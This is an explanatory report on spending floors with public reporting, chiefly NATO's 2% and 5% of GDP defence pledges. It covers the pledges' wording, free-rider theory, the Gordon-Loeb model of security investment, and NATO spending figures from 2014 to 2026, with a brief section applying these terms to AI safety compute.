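# Minimum spending pledges and public reporting in defence, company security and AI safety

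## What a spending floor with public reporting is

A spending floor is a minimum amount, or a minimum share of a stated total, that a party promises or is required to spend on a purpose. Governments and companies have promised floors for defence, computer security and, more recently, AI safety research. The party that makes the promise often also supplies the figures that outsiders use to judge whether it kept its promise.

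The best-documented spending floor belongs to NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. In 2014 the leaders of its member countries agreed to aim to spend 2% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) on defence. In 2025 they raised the figure to 5% by 2035. Every year NATO publishes a table with each member's percentage, but no court can fine a member that falls short. It is hard to tell whether an arrangement like this has any effect, since governments also raise defence budgets when they are frightened. The question throughout this report is when a promised share, reported by the party that promised it, changes what that party spends and what the spending achieves.

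### The five parts

A spending floor with public reporting has a purpose, a minimum, a denominator, a deadline and a report. A party that wants to keep its promise while spending as little as possible can exploit any of them.

The purpose is what the money is for. NATO's leaders tied their percentage to the alliance's "capability targets", the forces and equipment that each member is supposed to provide. A purpose also needs a rule about which spending counts. NATO's written rule includes military pensions in defence spending but excludes civil defence.

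The minimum in a spending pledge is a number, such as NATO's 2% of GDP. Rynning, in *Why NATO’s defence pledge matters*, traced the 2% to staff work at NATO headquarters. The median member had spent 2.05% of GDP between 1991 and 2003, so half the alliance already spent more than 2%, and the target was meant to raise spending in the other half. Techau (2015), in *The Politics of 2 Percent*, found no convincing reason to choose 2% over 1.5% or 3%, though he reported a senior NATO planner's repeated claim that 2% would, almost by coincidence, pay for everything the alliance had found lacking. Both accounts could be true. A target near the existing median also has a political advantage, because half the signatories don't need to spend more to meet it.

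The denominator is the total that the minimum is a share of. When the denominator is GDP, the required sum grows with the economy, which Rynning counted as a merit. But the ratio can also change when spending doesn't. A country with a GDP of €1,000 billion and a defence budget of €19 billion spends 1.9%. If a recession cuts GDP to €950 billion, the same €19 billion is exactly 2%, and the country meets a 2% floor without spending more. Luxembourg, whose GDP is very large for its population, uses gross national income instead (roughly, its residents' income, which excludes what foreign commuters and foreign owners earn there), according to Chronicle.lu, a local news site. Techau noted that critics would prefer to measure defence as a share of government spending, because that is the total politicians divide up.

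The deadline is the date by which the promise must be met. In 2014, NATO's leaders gave themselves ten years, and Techau thought they risked almost nothing by signing, since hardly any of them would still hold office in 2024.

Outsiders learn from the public report whether a spending pledge has been kept. In a self-assessed report, the party that made the pledge supplies the figures on its own compliance. Verification means that someone else checks those figures. NATO starts from national spending and restates it using a common definition. It has published an annual compendium on that basis since 1963, and warns that the figures may differ considerably from those in national budgets.

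### From a spokesman's remark to 5% of GDP

NATO's spokesman, James Appathurai, made the 2% guideline public informally on 8 June 2006, during a meeting of defence ministers. He told reporters that members had committed to "endeavour" to reach it, and immediately added that this was "not a hard commitment that they will do it", according to the transcript that NATO (2006) published. In NATO's *Final communique* (2006), from the same day, the ministers approved new planning guidance but mentioned no percentage. The 2006 guideline had a number, a purpose and a denominator, but no deadline.

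NATO heads of state and government took up the 2% figure themselves on 5 September 2014, at a summit in Wales, about six months after Russia annexed Crimea. In NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014), members already at 2% undertook to "aim to continue". Members below it undertook to halt any decline in defence spending, to "aim to increase" it in real terms as GDP grew, and to "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". The common shorthand that members promised to spend 2% is therefore wrong, since only the undertaking to halt declines lacked the word "aim". Sceptical Scot's *NATO's 2% target out of reach* (2015) pointed out that the leaders had also declined to promise that increases would match GDP growth. A member could therefore raise its budget every year and keep its pledge while its percentage fell.

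The same paragraph of the declaration sets another floor, measured as a share of the defence budget. Members that spent more than 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment, including the related research and development, "will continue to do so"; the others would aim to get there within a decade. This guards against a budget that goes almost entirely on salaries and pensions. A government could still raise the equipment share by cutting its other defence spending, and in 2023 the leaders addressed this by stating that members should meet the 20% together with the 2%. The leaders at Wales also promised that their forces would meet agreed standards for deployability and sustainability (whether units can go where the alliance needs them, and stay there), and that members would review national progress annually.

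Douglas Lute, the American ambassador to NATO at the time, explained the soft wording in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024). He recalled that the declaration needed the consent of all 28 members, and that his German colleague had "move towards" put in at the last minute where others wanted "be at". By Lute's account, a large ally could have spent one euro more at the end of the decade and still have honoured the text. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Wales Summit* recorded that the United States and NATO's secretary general had reportedly wanted binding commitments on a shorter schedule. NATO's website now describes the pledge as stronger than the text the leaders signed, saying they agreed "to commit 2% of their national GDP to defence spending".

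People called 2% a "floor" long before the texts justified it. Victoria Nuland, an earlier American ambassador, called it the "unofficial floor" in 2006, according to Techau. The Wales declaration used the phrase "a minimum of 2%", but only to describe the guideline. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, still said only that 2% was "increasingly considered a floor, not a ceiling" (*Pre-Summit press conference*, 2022). At the Vilnius summit on 11 July 2023, the leaders made "an enduring commitment to invest at least 2%" of GDP annually, and NATO's *Vilnius Summit Communiqué* (2023) no longer included the words "aim" and "towards". The leaders also dropped the date. AP's *NATO allies pledge to spend 2% of GDP on their militaries* (2023) reported that they had set no timetable. Although the commitment was annual, nobody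 can have read it as applying at once, because most members were below 2% that summer.

The current commitment is in NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (25 June 2025), in which allies "commit to invest 5% of GDP annually" by 2035. They will allocate "at least 3.5%" to core defence spending, as defined by NATO. They will also "account for up to 1.5%" on defence-related spending, a wider category that includes critical infrastructure, computer networks, civil preparedness and the arms industry. Read literally, the 1.5% is a cap on how much the wider category can contribute to the 5%. A member that spends 3.5% on core defence and 1% on the wider category meets the core floor but misses the total.

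Perot (2025), an analyst at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels, thinks the wider 1.5% category is mostly creative accounting, meant to reach a round number that President Trump had asked for. The reporting rules fit this reading, since members must submit annual plans with a "credible, incremental path" to 3.5% but apparently no plans for the other 1.5%. According to press reports that Perot cites, Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom opposed a fixed yearly increase of 0.2% of GDP, so members can leave most of the increase to the last few years. A review in 2029 gives reluctant governments a further reason to wait. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) noted that there is no new target for equipment, and NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) reported progress on the Hague commitment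 without setting a new percentage.

It is not settled which allies made the promise. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said he had won an exemption. Mark Rutte, the secretary general, denied that any opt-out or side deal existed, in Belga News Agency's *No exceptions to increased NATO spending target, says secretary-general*. A year later, CSIS described Spain as exempt. Perot found support for both positions in the text. The English version says "Allies commit" where leaders normally write "we", so it might cover only some allies, while the French says "les Alliés", which means all of them. Both versions are equally valid. The English word alone is weak evidence, since the leaders at Wales had also written "Allies" in the key lines. Perot's guess that the ambiguity was a deliberate compromise still seems right, because Sánchez and Rutte could each point to a version that supported him.

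### Promises, legal duties and explanations

NATO's 2% and 5% spending targets are non-binding pledges, meaning public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 obliges members to maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack, but JURIST's *Spain rejects NATO’s 5% defense spending guideline* (2025) explained that the treaty contains no percentage and that both targets are political benchmarks. The heads of government who make the pledges also do not fully control the money, because national parliaments vote on the budgets.

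A legal duty differs in that somebody can enforce it, though they may choose not to. Perot uses the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact as a comparison, which limits government deficits to 3% of GDP and public debt to 60%. Eurozone countries report on their budgets every year, as NATO members do, but the EU can also fine a country that fails to correct a breach. It has never done so, and countries have kept to the limits very unevenly over thirty years.

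A duty to comply or explain falls between a promise to spend and a legal duty to spend. It is common in corporate governance codes, including the United Kingdom's. A company that departs from the standard is in breach only if it does not publish its reasons. The annual plans that NATO members agreed to in 2025 partly resemble this rule, but they cover future spending, and the Hague declaration does not require members to explain a missed target afterwards.

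### What the percentage measures

A share of GDP is an input measure, which counts the money or resources used. An output measure counts what they produced, such as ready forces or, in a company, fewer security breaches. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute interview, Jordan Becker, an American army officer and academic who worked at the US mission to NATO during the Wales negotiations, described three levels, each harder to measure well than the one before. Inputs are the sums in the defence budget. Intermediate outputs are tanks, aircraft and trucks, and the ability to deploy and sustain them, which is harder to count. Final outputs are whether anyone has invaded and whether people live in safety.

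Techau complained that the 2% figure is a very poor guide to what a country's forces can do, or whether its government would ever deploy them. NATO recognises this and, by Rynning's count, has eleven indicators of members' efforts. Two are the 2% and the 20%, and most of the others concern deployability and sustainability, but the public argument is nearly all about the 2%. Lute said that inputs were simply what 28 governments could agree on. He also said that NATO is reluctant to publish how far members have supplied the forces its regional defence plans require, because the figures might reveal weaknesses to an enemy and might embarrass the members concerned.

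Becker defends the input measure with evidence. He found a very tight correlation between what allies spend and the military equipment they have, tighter than he had expected, and concluded that "you get what you pay for". That is a fair answer to anyone who hopes for strong forces on a small budget, but it answers Techau less well, because equipment is the part of military strength that most obviously costs money, and Becker's claim covers only what he could measure.

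### Compliance and additional spending

A party complies when its reported figure reaches the minimum. Additional spending is spending that would not have happened without the pledge. Either can occur without the other. According to Sceptical Scot, the United States stayed above 2% while cutting national defence, on its own budget definition, from 4.7% of GDP in 2010 to 3.5% in 2014, with 2.6% planned for 2020. The same article judged that most governments' existing plans were already compatible with the promise to halt any decline. Conversely, a member that went from 1% to 1.8% of GDP because of the pledge would be reported as missing the minimum even though it had nearly doubled the share it spent.

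A party can comply more cheaply by relabelling, which means counting existing or loosely related spending towards the floor without spending any more on its purpose. Perot gives the example of the Italian government, which was considering whether to count a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily towards its NATO commitment.

A table can show whether a party complied, but not how much it spent because of the pledge, since nobody can observe what it would have spent otherwise. Lute answers critics of the soft wording at NATO's 2014 Wales summit by pointing out that 23 of 32 members had reached 2% by 2024. That is a good answer to those who predicted failure, but the count alone can't separate the pledge's effect from that of the largest war in Europe since 1945, which took place during the same ten years.

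### Terms for artificial intelligence

The same terms apply to AI, with a few additions. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Compute is the computing capacity used to train, study and run these models. It is expensive and scarce enough that developers ration it internally, so a spending floor can be set as a percentage of compute, much as it can of a budget. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used compute this way when it pledged 20% in 2023. Capability research is meant to make models able to do more. Safety research is meant to make them less dangerous, for instance by testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or looking for signs that it deceives its users. Safety compute is the part of a developer's compute that goes to safety research or to monitoring models in use for safety reasons. The two kinds of research overlap.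 A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell, so a developer with a floor to meet could classify the work as either.

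## Theory: why groups underspend on security and what a pledge can change

A promise to spend a minimum on security makes sense only if the parties would otherwise spend too little. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why allies would do so even if none of them is lazy or dishonest. It starts from two complaints about NATO. The alliance never fielded as many divisions as its members had declared necessary, and the smaller members mostly spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the larger ones. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%.

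### Security as a shared good

Olson and Zeckhauser treated an alliance's security as a public good, meaning that nobody can stop non-payers from benefiting or that an extra user costs the others little or nothing. For example, once NATO was defending Germany and France against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium as well added almost no cost.

In the model, a government buys security until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to its own country. If that unit costs c and is worth b₁ to the first country, b₂ to the second and so on, each country that buys any stops when its own b equals c. But every member benefits from the unit, so the alliance would do best to keep buying until b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c. This sum is larger than any single b, so the members buy less security than is best for the alliance.

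The model also explains why large members pay more than their share. Suppose a big country would buy 100 units of security on its own, and a small one would buy 30. If they become allies, the big country still buys 100 and the small one buys nothing, since it already has more than it would have bought. This extreme result assumes that saving money on defence doesn't make a government want more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that a milder imbalance remains without that assumption. A country twice the size of its ally, and otherwise identical, values each extra unit twice as highly but pays the same price for it. If the two start by contributing in proportion to their size, either the large one will want to contribute more or the small one will want to contribute less.

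They allowed one exception: in all-out war or extreme insecurity, a country may spend everything it can on defence whatever its allies do. Britain, for example, did not relax its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew. In such periods allies share the burden more evenly, though their total spending is still too low.

To test the model, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, which is significant at the 5% level, but it depends heavily on individual countries. It falls to about 0.36, which is no longer significant, if the United States is left out, and rises to about 0.73 if Portugal is left out instead. Portugal, one of the smallest members, was fighting an independence movement in Angola and spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States.

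### Private benefits

Portugal's army in Angola served Portugal's own interests, and Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that such private benefits weaken their prediction. They concluded that an alliance may have larger forces when its members distrust one another, because each then has its own reasons to arm. *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures* (2010) makes the related argument that defence spending benefits the whole alliance when members share interests and commitment, but mainly benefits the spender when they don't.

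Later economists built on this point with a "joint product" model, in which one defence budget produces several kinds of benefit at once. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, placed nuclear deterrence at the shared end of the range, because a believable threat to retaliate protects fifteen allies as well as it protects one. Conventional troops are only partly shared, since soldiers guarding one stretch of border leave another exposed. British forces in the Falklands and Greek and Turkish forces on Cyprus are at the private end, because they do little for anyone else. A country can rely less on its allies when more of the benefit comes only from its own spending.

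On this account, NATO's burden sharing should change with its strategy, and Sandler and Murdoch argued that it did. Until 1966 the alliance relied on the American nuclear threat, which fit the original model. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", a doctrine of answering an attack in proportion, which required conventional forces from every member. A member that neglected its army then risked becoming the weak point where an enemy would attack. For 1990–99, they found no evidence that large allies bore a disproportionate share of the burden for small ones. They expected the imbalance to return as the alliance grew and its missions changed, though the only sign of it by then was a tiny, statistically insignificant upward drift.

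The joint-product reply convincingly explains who pays, but an even burden doesn't show that the total is adequate, since every member could be underspending by the same proportion. The reply also raises a problem for floors set as a share of GDP. A government needs no pledge to buy what benefits only itself, yet spending on a garrison in the Falklands counts towards the floor in the same way as spending on a brigade on NATO's eastern border.

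### An illustration with five members

Suppose five equal members can each buy security at a price of 1 per unit, and every unit is worth 0.4 to each of the five, whoever buys it. A member that buys a unit pays 1 for a benefit of 0.4, so no member buys any, although each unit would be worth 2 to the group. If each bought one unit, each would pay 1, receive 2, and be better off by 1. But a member that bought nothing while the other four each bought a unit would be better off by 1.6. The University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances* presents a two-country version as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both contributed than if neither did.

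Olson and Zeckhauser's preferred remedy was to share the cost of each additional unit. If the five split it equally, each member pays 0.2 for a unit worth 0.4 to it, so all of them want more. NATO already paid for its common pipelines and supply depots this way, with each ally covering an agreed percentage. For those projects the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income than big ones. This comparison makes cost sharing look somewhat more effective than it was, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, many of which were small.

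A spending floor does not change the price of a unit. Suppose the five members each promise to buy one unit and to publish a report on whether they did. Each member then picks whichever of three options leaves it best off. It can buy the unit at a net cost of 0.6, miss the floor openly and accept consequences such as embarrassment and criticism from allies, or relabel existing spending so that it appears to meet the floor.

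| Cost of falling short | Cost of relabelling | Cheapest choice | Members reported as meeting the floor | Units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Fall short | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Relabel | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Relabel | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Spend | 5 of 5 | 5 |

The pledge produces spending only when a party would lose more than 0.6 by falling short and more than 0.6 by relabelling. Public pressure alone can raise the loss from falling short from 0.3 to 0.8, but the party still won't buy a single unit if it loses little by relabelling. Readers of the published report also can't tell the last row of the table from the two above it. In practice, a party can relabel whatever will easily be accepted and pay for the rest.

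Verification works by making relabelling riskier. If the penalty for falling short is 0.8, and a member caught relabelling bears that plus 0.2 for having misled people, the total penalty for getting caught is 1.0. If redescribing old spending also takes 0.1 in effort, the expected cost of relabelling is 0.1 plus the probability of getting caught. Relabelling stops being worthwhile when this cost passes 0.6, which happens when the probability passes one half. In this example, an auditor who catches 40% of cases therefore doesn't deter relabelling, but one who catches 60% does.

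If members lose only 0.3 by falling short, the same auditor makes their reports accurate but doesn't make anyone spend more. Once the chance of detection exceeds 40%, members lose more by relabelling than by openly missing the floor, so they stop relabelling and admit the shortfall. Verification also depends on what counts towards the pledge. If the definition is loose enough to include a bridge or a road, an auditor who applies it faithfully will find no violation when a member counts one.

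The net cost of spending can also change. If a unit brings its buyer a private benefit of 0.3, the net cost falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and much weaker pressure is enough. A rising threat also lowers the net cost. Suppose the penalty for falling short is 0.5, relabelling is expensive, and a nearby invasion raises the value of each unit to each member from 0.4 to 0.7. Before the invasion, members miss the floor because the penalty is less than the net cost of 0.6. Afterwards, the net cost is only 0.3, so they spend. Without the pledge they still would not spend, because 0.7 is less than the price of 1. The invasion and the pledge were both necessary, so the increase cannot be attributed to either one alone.

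The embarrassment of missing a spending floor probably also depends on how many other members have met it. Suppose falling short lowers a member's payoff by 0.25 for every other member that has met the floor. A member with four compliant allies would then lose 1 by falling short, so it spends, while a member whose allies have all missed the floor would lose nothing and doesn't. Everyone complying and nobody complying are therefore both stable. Chalmers (2015) described this kind of dynamic for NATO in *Defense Spending*, arguing that the failure of Britain's neighbours to reach 2% would weaken Britain's own commitment, and that Britain's departure from the target would in turn weaken the norm for the rest.

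Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that pressure of this sort could be strong enough. They called moral suasion ineffective because small countries have solid reasons of national interest to contribute little, and they expected American lectures about fair shares to do harm. They had some evidence from the United Nations, which published quotas for its members. Among 97 members in 1961, larger economies tended to pay a higher percentage of their assessed contributions (a correlation of 0.40), even though members that fell behind could lose prestige and membership rights. Quotas with a reputational penalty therefore did not remove the imbalance, though they may still have raised contributions.

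The example also takes the floor as given, whereas real signatories negotiate it and have an incentive to choose one that requires little extra spending. Chalmers noted, for example, that the Wales promise to halt cuts applied in cash terms, so inflation could still reduce what a budget bought. Whether allies signed mainly because the pledge suited their existing interests matters a good deal when interpreting statistical studies of its effect.

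### What a company would choose for itself

A company protecting its own data keeps most of the direct benefit, so a minimum spending requirement may seem unnecessary. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much such a company should spend if it counts only its own losses.

In their model a firm owns some information, such as a list of customers. L is the money it would lose in a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no new protection, so its expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers that probability to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to make

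[v − S(z, v)]L − z

as large as possible. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar helps, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. They also assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes, and that it can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost. They then studied two families of functions for S, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

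- S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α above 0 and β at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), with α above 0

For both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. In the second family, v^(αz + 1) can be rewritten as v·e^(−kz), with k = −α ln v, so each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Spending is best when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which gives z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is ln(y)/y, where y = kvL. That share is largest when y = e, where it equals 1/e.

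Most cases come out lower. In the first family with β = 1, the maximum is 25%. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with L = $400,000, v = 1 and α = 0.00001, the firm should spend $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach. The best level of spending doesn't always rise with vulnerability. With the same L and α in the second family, the firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe, or above about 0.7, because protecting it is too expensive. Gordon and Loeb's example of information that is too expensive to protect is a plan to sell part of a business, when so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much.

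The 37% figure can't justify a minimum, because it is an upper limit on what is worth spending. It is also a share of expected loss, which may be unrelated to a firm's revenue or IT budget. The limit doesn't hold for every kind of protection. If a $95,000 system would remove a $100,000 expected loss and nothing cheaper would help, the firm should buy it and spend 95% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb excluded such all-or-nothing purchases from their model, and said the model is not meant for public assets or catastrophic losses.

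For anyone deciding whether to leave security spending to the firm, a more serious gap is that L includes only the firm's own losses. If a breach in the same example would also cost the firm's customers $1.2 million, the total loss would be $1.6 million. The formula then gives a best spending level of $300,000, three times what the firm would choose, and the chance of a breach falls to a quarter instead of a half. The firm underspends even though its arithmetic is correct, because three quarters of the harm would fall on other people. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) called this "rational underinvestment".

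Customers could punish a careless firm by leaving, but they usually can't see what it spends on security. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* models firms that may try to signal their spending to attract clients and still spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct the shortfall by imposing a minimum level of investment, or the law can correct it by shifting the cost of attacks from clients to firms. In the example, a firm liable for the whole $1.6 million would choose to spend $300,000 without being required to. Liability also means no official needs to work out the right figure, but it fails when victims can't trace the harm to a firm or when the firm can't afford to pay. The case for a regulator-imposed minimum is therefore strongest for very large or untraceable harms. That case doesn't extend to a voluntary pledge with self-assessed reports, which would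 still leave the firm with the three choices in the five-member example.

### The argument over a fixed share

Even where parties spend too little, a fixed percentage is not necessarily the right remedy. One objection is that it rewards spending regardless of results. If one of the five members found a way to buy its unit for 0.7 instead of 1, the group would be just as safe, but that member would fall short of a floor of 1 unless it wasted 0.3. Similarly, a government that raises military pay without recruiting anyone moves closer to spending 2% of GDP.

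Setting the same spending share for everyone also ignores differences in danger and in what money can achieve. Chalmers pointed out that Spain and Italy worried about North Africa, while Britain and France wanted to be able to fight well outside Europe. Latvia and Lithuania had typically spent less than 1% of GDP on defence since joining NATO, despite the 2% target, but committed to sharp increases once Russia alarmed them. He expected spending to depend mainly on such national judgements, with common targets used to coordinate them. Gordon and Loeb's results suggest a similar problem for companies, since two firms with equal IT budgets can have very different expected losses, and the more vulnerable one may have less reason to spend on security.

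A minimum can also become a maximum. Once a party reaches the minimum, it no longer faces a penalty for falling short, and a finance minister can describe any further spending as optional. The United States stayed above 2%, so it took on no obligation to halt its post-2010 defence cuts. After a legal minimum for company giving to social causes took effect in India, some companies that had been giving more cut back.

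A crude number is still easy to check and easy to demand. In the five-member example, anyone can see who is below 2%, which makes falling short more embarrassing, and an auditor can check a sum of money against a budget more easily than a claim about readiness. Without an agreed number, members choose their own. Sandler and Murdoch recorded that European allies answered American complaints by devising measures of burden that made their own contributions look better. A more sophisticated measure gives each party more room to do this, and governments may refuse to publish the results anyway, as NATO's members largely have with data on their forces.

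This argument holds only while the rule about what counts towards the pledge stays strict. Deciding whether a bridge is a defence project is harder than dividing by GDP. The argument is also stronger when spending is far below the right level than when it is close. When the group has no security, a unit of security costs 1 and is worth 2, so spending roughly breaks even when half of it is wasted. As members approach what they need, another unit is worth less, and differences in risk and efficiency matter more than whether everyone has reached the same percentage.

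## What the reported figures show: NATO members from 2014 to 2026

In March 2026 NATO reported that every member with armed forces had spent at least 2% of GDP on defence in 2025. In June its secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that three of them had not, according to Radio Prague International's *NATO chief* (2026). Spending has risen a great deal by either account, but the count of members spending at least 2% is much less stable than it looks.

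### The count from 2014 to 2026

The March figures come from NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives each member's share for every year since 2014. NATO revised the most recent figures in July 2026. The revised figures below come from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank, and *Česko letos splní dvouprocentní cíl výdajů na obranu, ukazují odhady NATO* (2026) by iDNES.cz, a Czech news site. A member counts as reaching 2% if its share rounds to 2.00%.

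| Year | Members at 2% or more | Europe and Canada combined, % of GDP | Members at 20% on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 | 1.40 | 7 |
| 2018 | 5 of 28 | 1.48 | 12 |
| 2020 | 8 of 29 | 1.69 | 15 |
| 2022 | 7 of 29 | 1.62 | 22 |
| 2024 | 18 of 31 | 1.97 | 27 |
| 2025, estimate of March 2026 | 31 of 31 | 2.33 | 28 |
| 2025, revision of July 2026 | 28 of 31 | 2.31 | – |
| 2026, estimate of July 2026 | 30 of 31 | 2.53 | 30 |

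The totals are one lower than NATO's membership because Iceland has no armed forces and NATO gives no spending figure for it. Poleg's *NATO defense spending by country* leaves Iceland out of its ranking for the same reason. NATO includes Iceland's GDP when calculating the combined share for Europe and Canada, but Iceland makes up only about 0.1% of the group's GDP.

The number of NATO members spending at least 2% of GDP on defence rose by only four between 2014 and 2022. Over the same period, Europe and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation, according to CSIS. About three quarters of that increase came from countries that were still below 2% in 2022, so the number of members at 2% does not reflect it.

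The totals also slightly overstate growth. According to NATO's annual report, Europe and Canada more than doubled their spending in real terms between 2014 and 2025, an increase of 106%. Four countries, including Finland and Sweden, joined during those years, and their budgets are in the later total but not the earlier one. With the same members in both years, the increase is about 99%. American spending fell from 3.71% to 3.19% of GDP over the same period, so spending across the alliance rose only from 2.56% to 2.77%.

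Members met the equipment guideline much sooner than the 2% guideline, probably because it was cheaper. A country that spends 1% of GDP on defence, with 13% of that on equipment, can reach the 20% equipment guideline by moving 0.07% of GDP to equipment, but needs to spend another 1% of GDP to reach the 2% guideline. Luxembourg spent 45% of its defence budget on equipment in 2018, when the budget was 0.5% of GDP.

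A country can also miss the equipment guideline while spending more on equipment, as a share of GDP, than the two floors together require. In the March estimates, Estonia missed the guideline in 2025, with 19% of its defence spending going to equipment. But its defence budget was 3.42% of GDP, so it spent about 0.65% of GDP on equipment. A country exactly at both floors would spend 0.4%.

### Estimates and revisions

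The three members that Rutte named in June were Albania, Czechia and Slovenia. In March NATO had put their 2025 spending at 2.00%, 2.01% and 2.04%. In July it lowered the figures to 1.48%, 1.86% and 1.57%. ICDS explained that the July figures use official data on what members spent, while the March figures used their spending plans.

Rutte called the combined shortfall of $800 million marginal compared with the $571 billion that Europe and Canada spent, according to the Slovak news report *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky* (Topky.sk, 2026). It is marginal for the alliance, but it is about a tenth of what the three had reported in March.

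According to Lidovky.cz's *Výdaje na obranu budou prioritou, vzkázal šéf NATO. Česku hrozí propad* (2026), Jana Černochová, defence minister in the previous Czech government, responded to the March estimate by declaring an "end of doubts" and said the report refuted accusations that her government had invented its defence spending. Three months later the new prime minister, Andrej Babiš, blamed that government for missing the target.

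Many of the March estimates were close to the minimum. The German broadcaster DW listed ten members that had reported between 2.00% and 2.05%, including Belgium and Canada, which were both slightly below 2% before rounding.

Spain's estimate is odder. In NATO's (2025) tables, which use data up to 3 June 2025, Spain's planned spending for that year was €33,123 million, or 2.0000% of the GDP in the same tables. By March 2026 the estimate of Spain's GDP had risen, and planned spending had risen with it to €33,589 million, again 2.0000%. Adding up real payments would hardly give exactly 2% twice. Spain more likely multiplied its expected GDP by 0.02 and reported the result. The estimate seems to have held up, since Spain was not among the members that NATO moved below 2% in July, but in March it was evidence of little more than Spain's intention to spend 2%.

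NATO has also revised earlier counts. Its June 2024 report estimated that 23 members would reach 2% that year, but the current figure is 18. Douglas Lute, the former American ambassador, later used the figure of 23 to defend the Wales pledge. Figures that NATO no longer labels as estimates can also change. NATO's 2025 tables gave Albania's share for 2023 as 1.75%, and its March 2026 report gave it as 1.29%.

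Revisions sometimes raise a country's share, as when Estonia's for 2025 rose from 3.42% in March to at least 3.5% in July. But a government that plans to spend exactly 2% has no room for delayed deliveries or underspending, so its final figure can easily fall below that. The 2026 count of 30 out of 31 therefore reflects planned spending.

### When the denominator moves

A recession can lift a member over the floor without any extra spending. If output falls by 8%, for instance, a budget of 1.9% of GDP becomes 2.07%. In general, the new share is the old one multiplied by

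(1 + growth in spending) / (1 + growth in GDP).

France's defence spending rose from 1.82% of GDP in 2019 to 1.99% in 2020, mainly because output fell by 7.6% in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The spending itself rose by 1.1% after inflation. If output had stayed at its 2019 level, the share would have been 1.83%.

In Europe and Canada together, defence spending rose from 1.51% of GDP in 2019 to 1.69% in 2020. If output had stayed at its 2019 level, the share would have reached only 1.58%, so the recession accounts for about three fifths of the rise. The recession had much less effect on the number of members that reached 2%. Of the eight that did so in 2020, only Romania, at 2.01%, would have been below 2% with its 2019 output.

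The recovery then pushed members back below 2%. Lithuania spent 1.2% more on defence in 2021 than in 2020, but its economy grew by 6.4%, so its spending fell from 2.05% of GDP to 1.95%. According to a note in NATO's 2025 tables, Lithuania had met 2% on the GDP figures available in June 2021. A government can only budget against a forecast, so it may miss 2% because its economy grew more than expected.

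Prices can also change the denominator. Norway raised its defence budget by 15% in kroner in 2022, but higher oil and gas prices raised its GDP by about a third, so defence spending fell from 1.68% to 1.46% of GDP. NATO's tables record the budget increase as a 10% real cut because they adjust for prices across the whole economy, including the price of the gas Norway sold.

The largest change in a denominator was in Luxembourg, whose output in NATO's tables drops by about a third between 2022 and 2023. The drop fits the country's switch from GDP to gross national income, rather than a change in its economy. Its reported spending share rose from 0.57% to 1.00% that year, but would have been about 0.68% on the old denominator. Luxembourg's 2025 spending, which NATO put at 2.13% in March, is about 1.4% of its 2022 GDP. There is a decent case for the switch, but the claim that all 31 members had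 reached 2% depended on it.

### Poland, Germany, Canada and Spain

The table below shows defence spending as a share of GDP for these four members, which took very different routes to 2%. The 2025 column gives the March 2026 estimates.

| Member | 2014 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 3.76 | 4.30 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.39 |
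| Canada | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Spain | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 2.00 |

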